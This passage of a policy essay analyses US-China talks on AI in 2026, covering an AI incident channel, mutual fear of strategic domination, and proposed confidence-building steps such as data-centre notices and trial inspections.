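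A channel also helps only if the other side answers. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Officials also have to know when to use the channel, but the White House text doesn't define an "incident", and Berkowitz notes that it is unclear what notice each side would have to give the other.

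Preventing a war that nobody wanted would be a large achievement, but B cannot learn from the channel how A would use a future advantage. An aggressive A has as much reason as a restrained one to avoid an accidental war, at least until it is ready for a deliberate one, so B learns almost nothing about A's intentions when A sets up the channel or answers promptly. The same is true of the wider talks about rogue agents and hackers, because aggressive and restrained governments both want to keep control of their own systems and keep biological weapons from terrorists.

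### How far fear of domination drives the talks

Officials on both sides say they are talking because of shared risks and misunderstandings. Neither the September texts nor Bessent's description of the Shenzhen understanding mentions domination or restraint. These accounts don't support reading the dialogue as an American attempt to reassure China about a decisive strategic advantage, or a Chinese attempt to obtain such reassurance.

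American officials have expressed this fear elsewhere. After Shenzhen, Trump repeated that "whoever wins SI wins", and Bessent told CNBC that the United States "must stay ahead". In September Bessent had warned that "there is no day after tomorrow" if China wins the AI race. Some of this is meant for voters, and Bessent also makes the practical argument that American laboratories need to stay ahead to defend the country against cyberattacks that use Chinese models. But an official who really believed that losing the race meant having no future would have good reason to refuse any agreement that slowed his own side down.

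Fear of domination therefore better explains what the talks leave out than why they began. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that Trump rejected slowing AI down or sharing it because the United States was ahead. Before the September summit, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, as Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports. After Shenzhen, he said he would accept "reasonable" regulation, but not if it destroyed "trillions of dollars of value". China's foreign ministry has dismissed American technology leaders' calls to slow down as "fear-mongering". American export controls, which affect the balance of power more than anything else in the relationship, were not on the agenda for the two sides' AI discussions in September.

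Distrust also affects how each side reads proposals meant to protect both. Trump called warnings about AI wiping out humanity a "sick conspiracy" to help China, while Chinese state media treated Amodei's call for a slowdown as a scheme to help the United States. Asia Times (2026) reports that before the September summit, Chinese commentators claimed that Washington wanted to talk only because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, and predicted that Washington would tighten its controls anyway. The November chip rules probably made that prediction look correct. American officials, in turn, accuse Chinese companies of systematically distilling American models, which Beijing denies.

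Analysts quoted in DNA India's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?* expected the competition for dominance to limit the September summit to symbolic agreements. That was slightly too pessimistic, because a working incident channel would be more than symbolic. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, suggested that the two sides might start with something easy, such as farm trade, to build mutual trust. This would do no harm, but Washington would learn little about whether China would keep an AI agreement by seeing it keep a promise to buy more American soybeans, because cheating on soybeans would gain China little and the United States could easily retaliate.

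### A next step aimed at the fear itself

The two governments could do more about this fear without creating new institutions. In Shenzhen they promised an action plan for a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". Diplomats use the phrase loosely, but in nuclear strategy, stability means that neither side would gain by striking first. The plan could put the military understanding in writing and add a commitment that neither country will use AI to disable the other's nuclear forces or the networks that control them. This would at least refer directly to what B fears, though by itself it would still be only a promise.

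They could support it by using the incident channel for routine notices as well as emergencies. Under a 1988 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union told each other at least 24 hours before they test-launched long-range missiles. The United States and China could give notice of every new data centre above, say, 100 megawatts and state its main purpose. Satellites can already spot 10-megawatt sites, so a government that did not report a larger one would risk getting caught. A few years of accurate notices would give each government modest evidence that the other is honest, and a false notice would be a useful warning.

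The exchange of testing methods could lead to a small trial of inspections. Each country would let a few of the other's inspectors visit one civilian data centre and compare its power use with the work its owner had declared. Human visits need no new technology. The trial would reveal little about either side's best models, but engineers would learn which secrets an inspection exposes. Letting in a rival's inspectors would also be a greater commitment from both governments than making a speech.

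None of this would limit the speed of AI development, so it would be compatible with both governments' refusal to slow down, and an arrangement between two countries is hardly the global governance that Kratsios objects to. The main risk is that accurate information can alarm a government as well as reassure it. If American notices showed a sudden wave of construction, China might conclude that the United States could gain a decisive advantage sooner than it had thought. In the earlier example, such a change was enough to make B prefer war. China might also resist, as the Soviet Union did in 1946, because the state that is behind often relies more on secrecy.

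Trump and Xi should have a chance to discuss such steps in December, when both plan to attend the G20 summit in Miami. The trade truce expires soon after, on 10 January 2027. If it collapses, Bessent and He will have to decide whether the dialogue they set up within the trade talks can continue without those talks.
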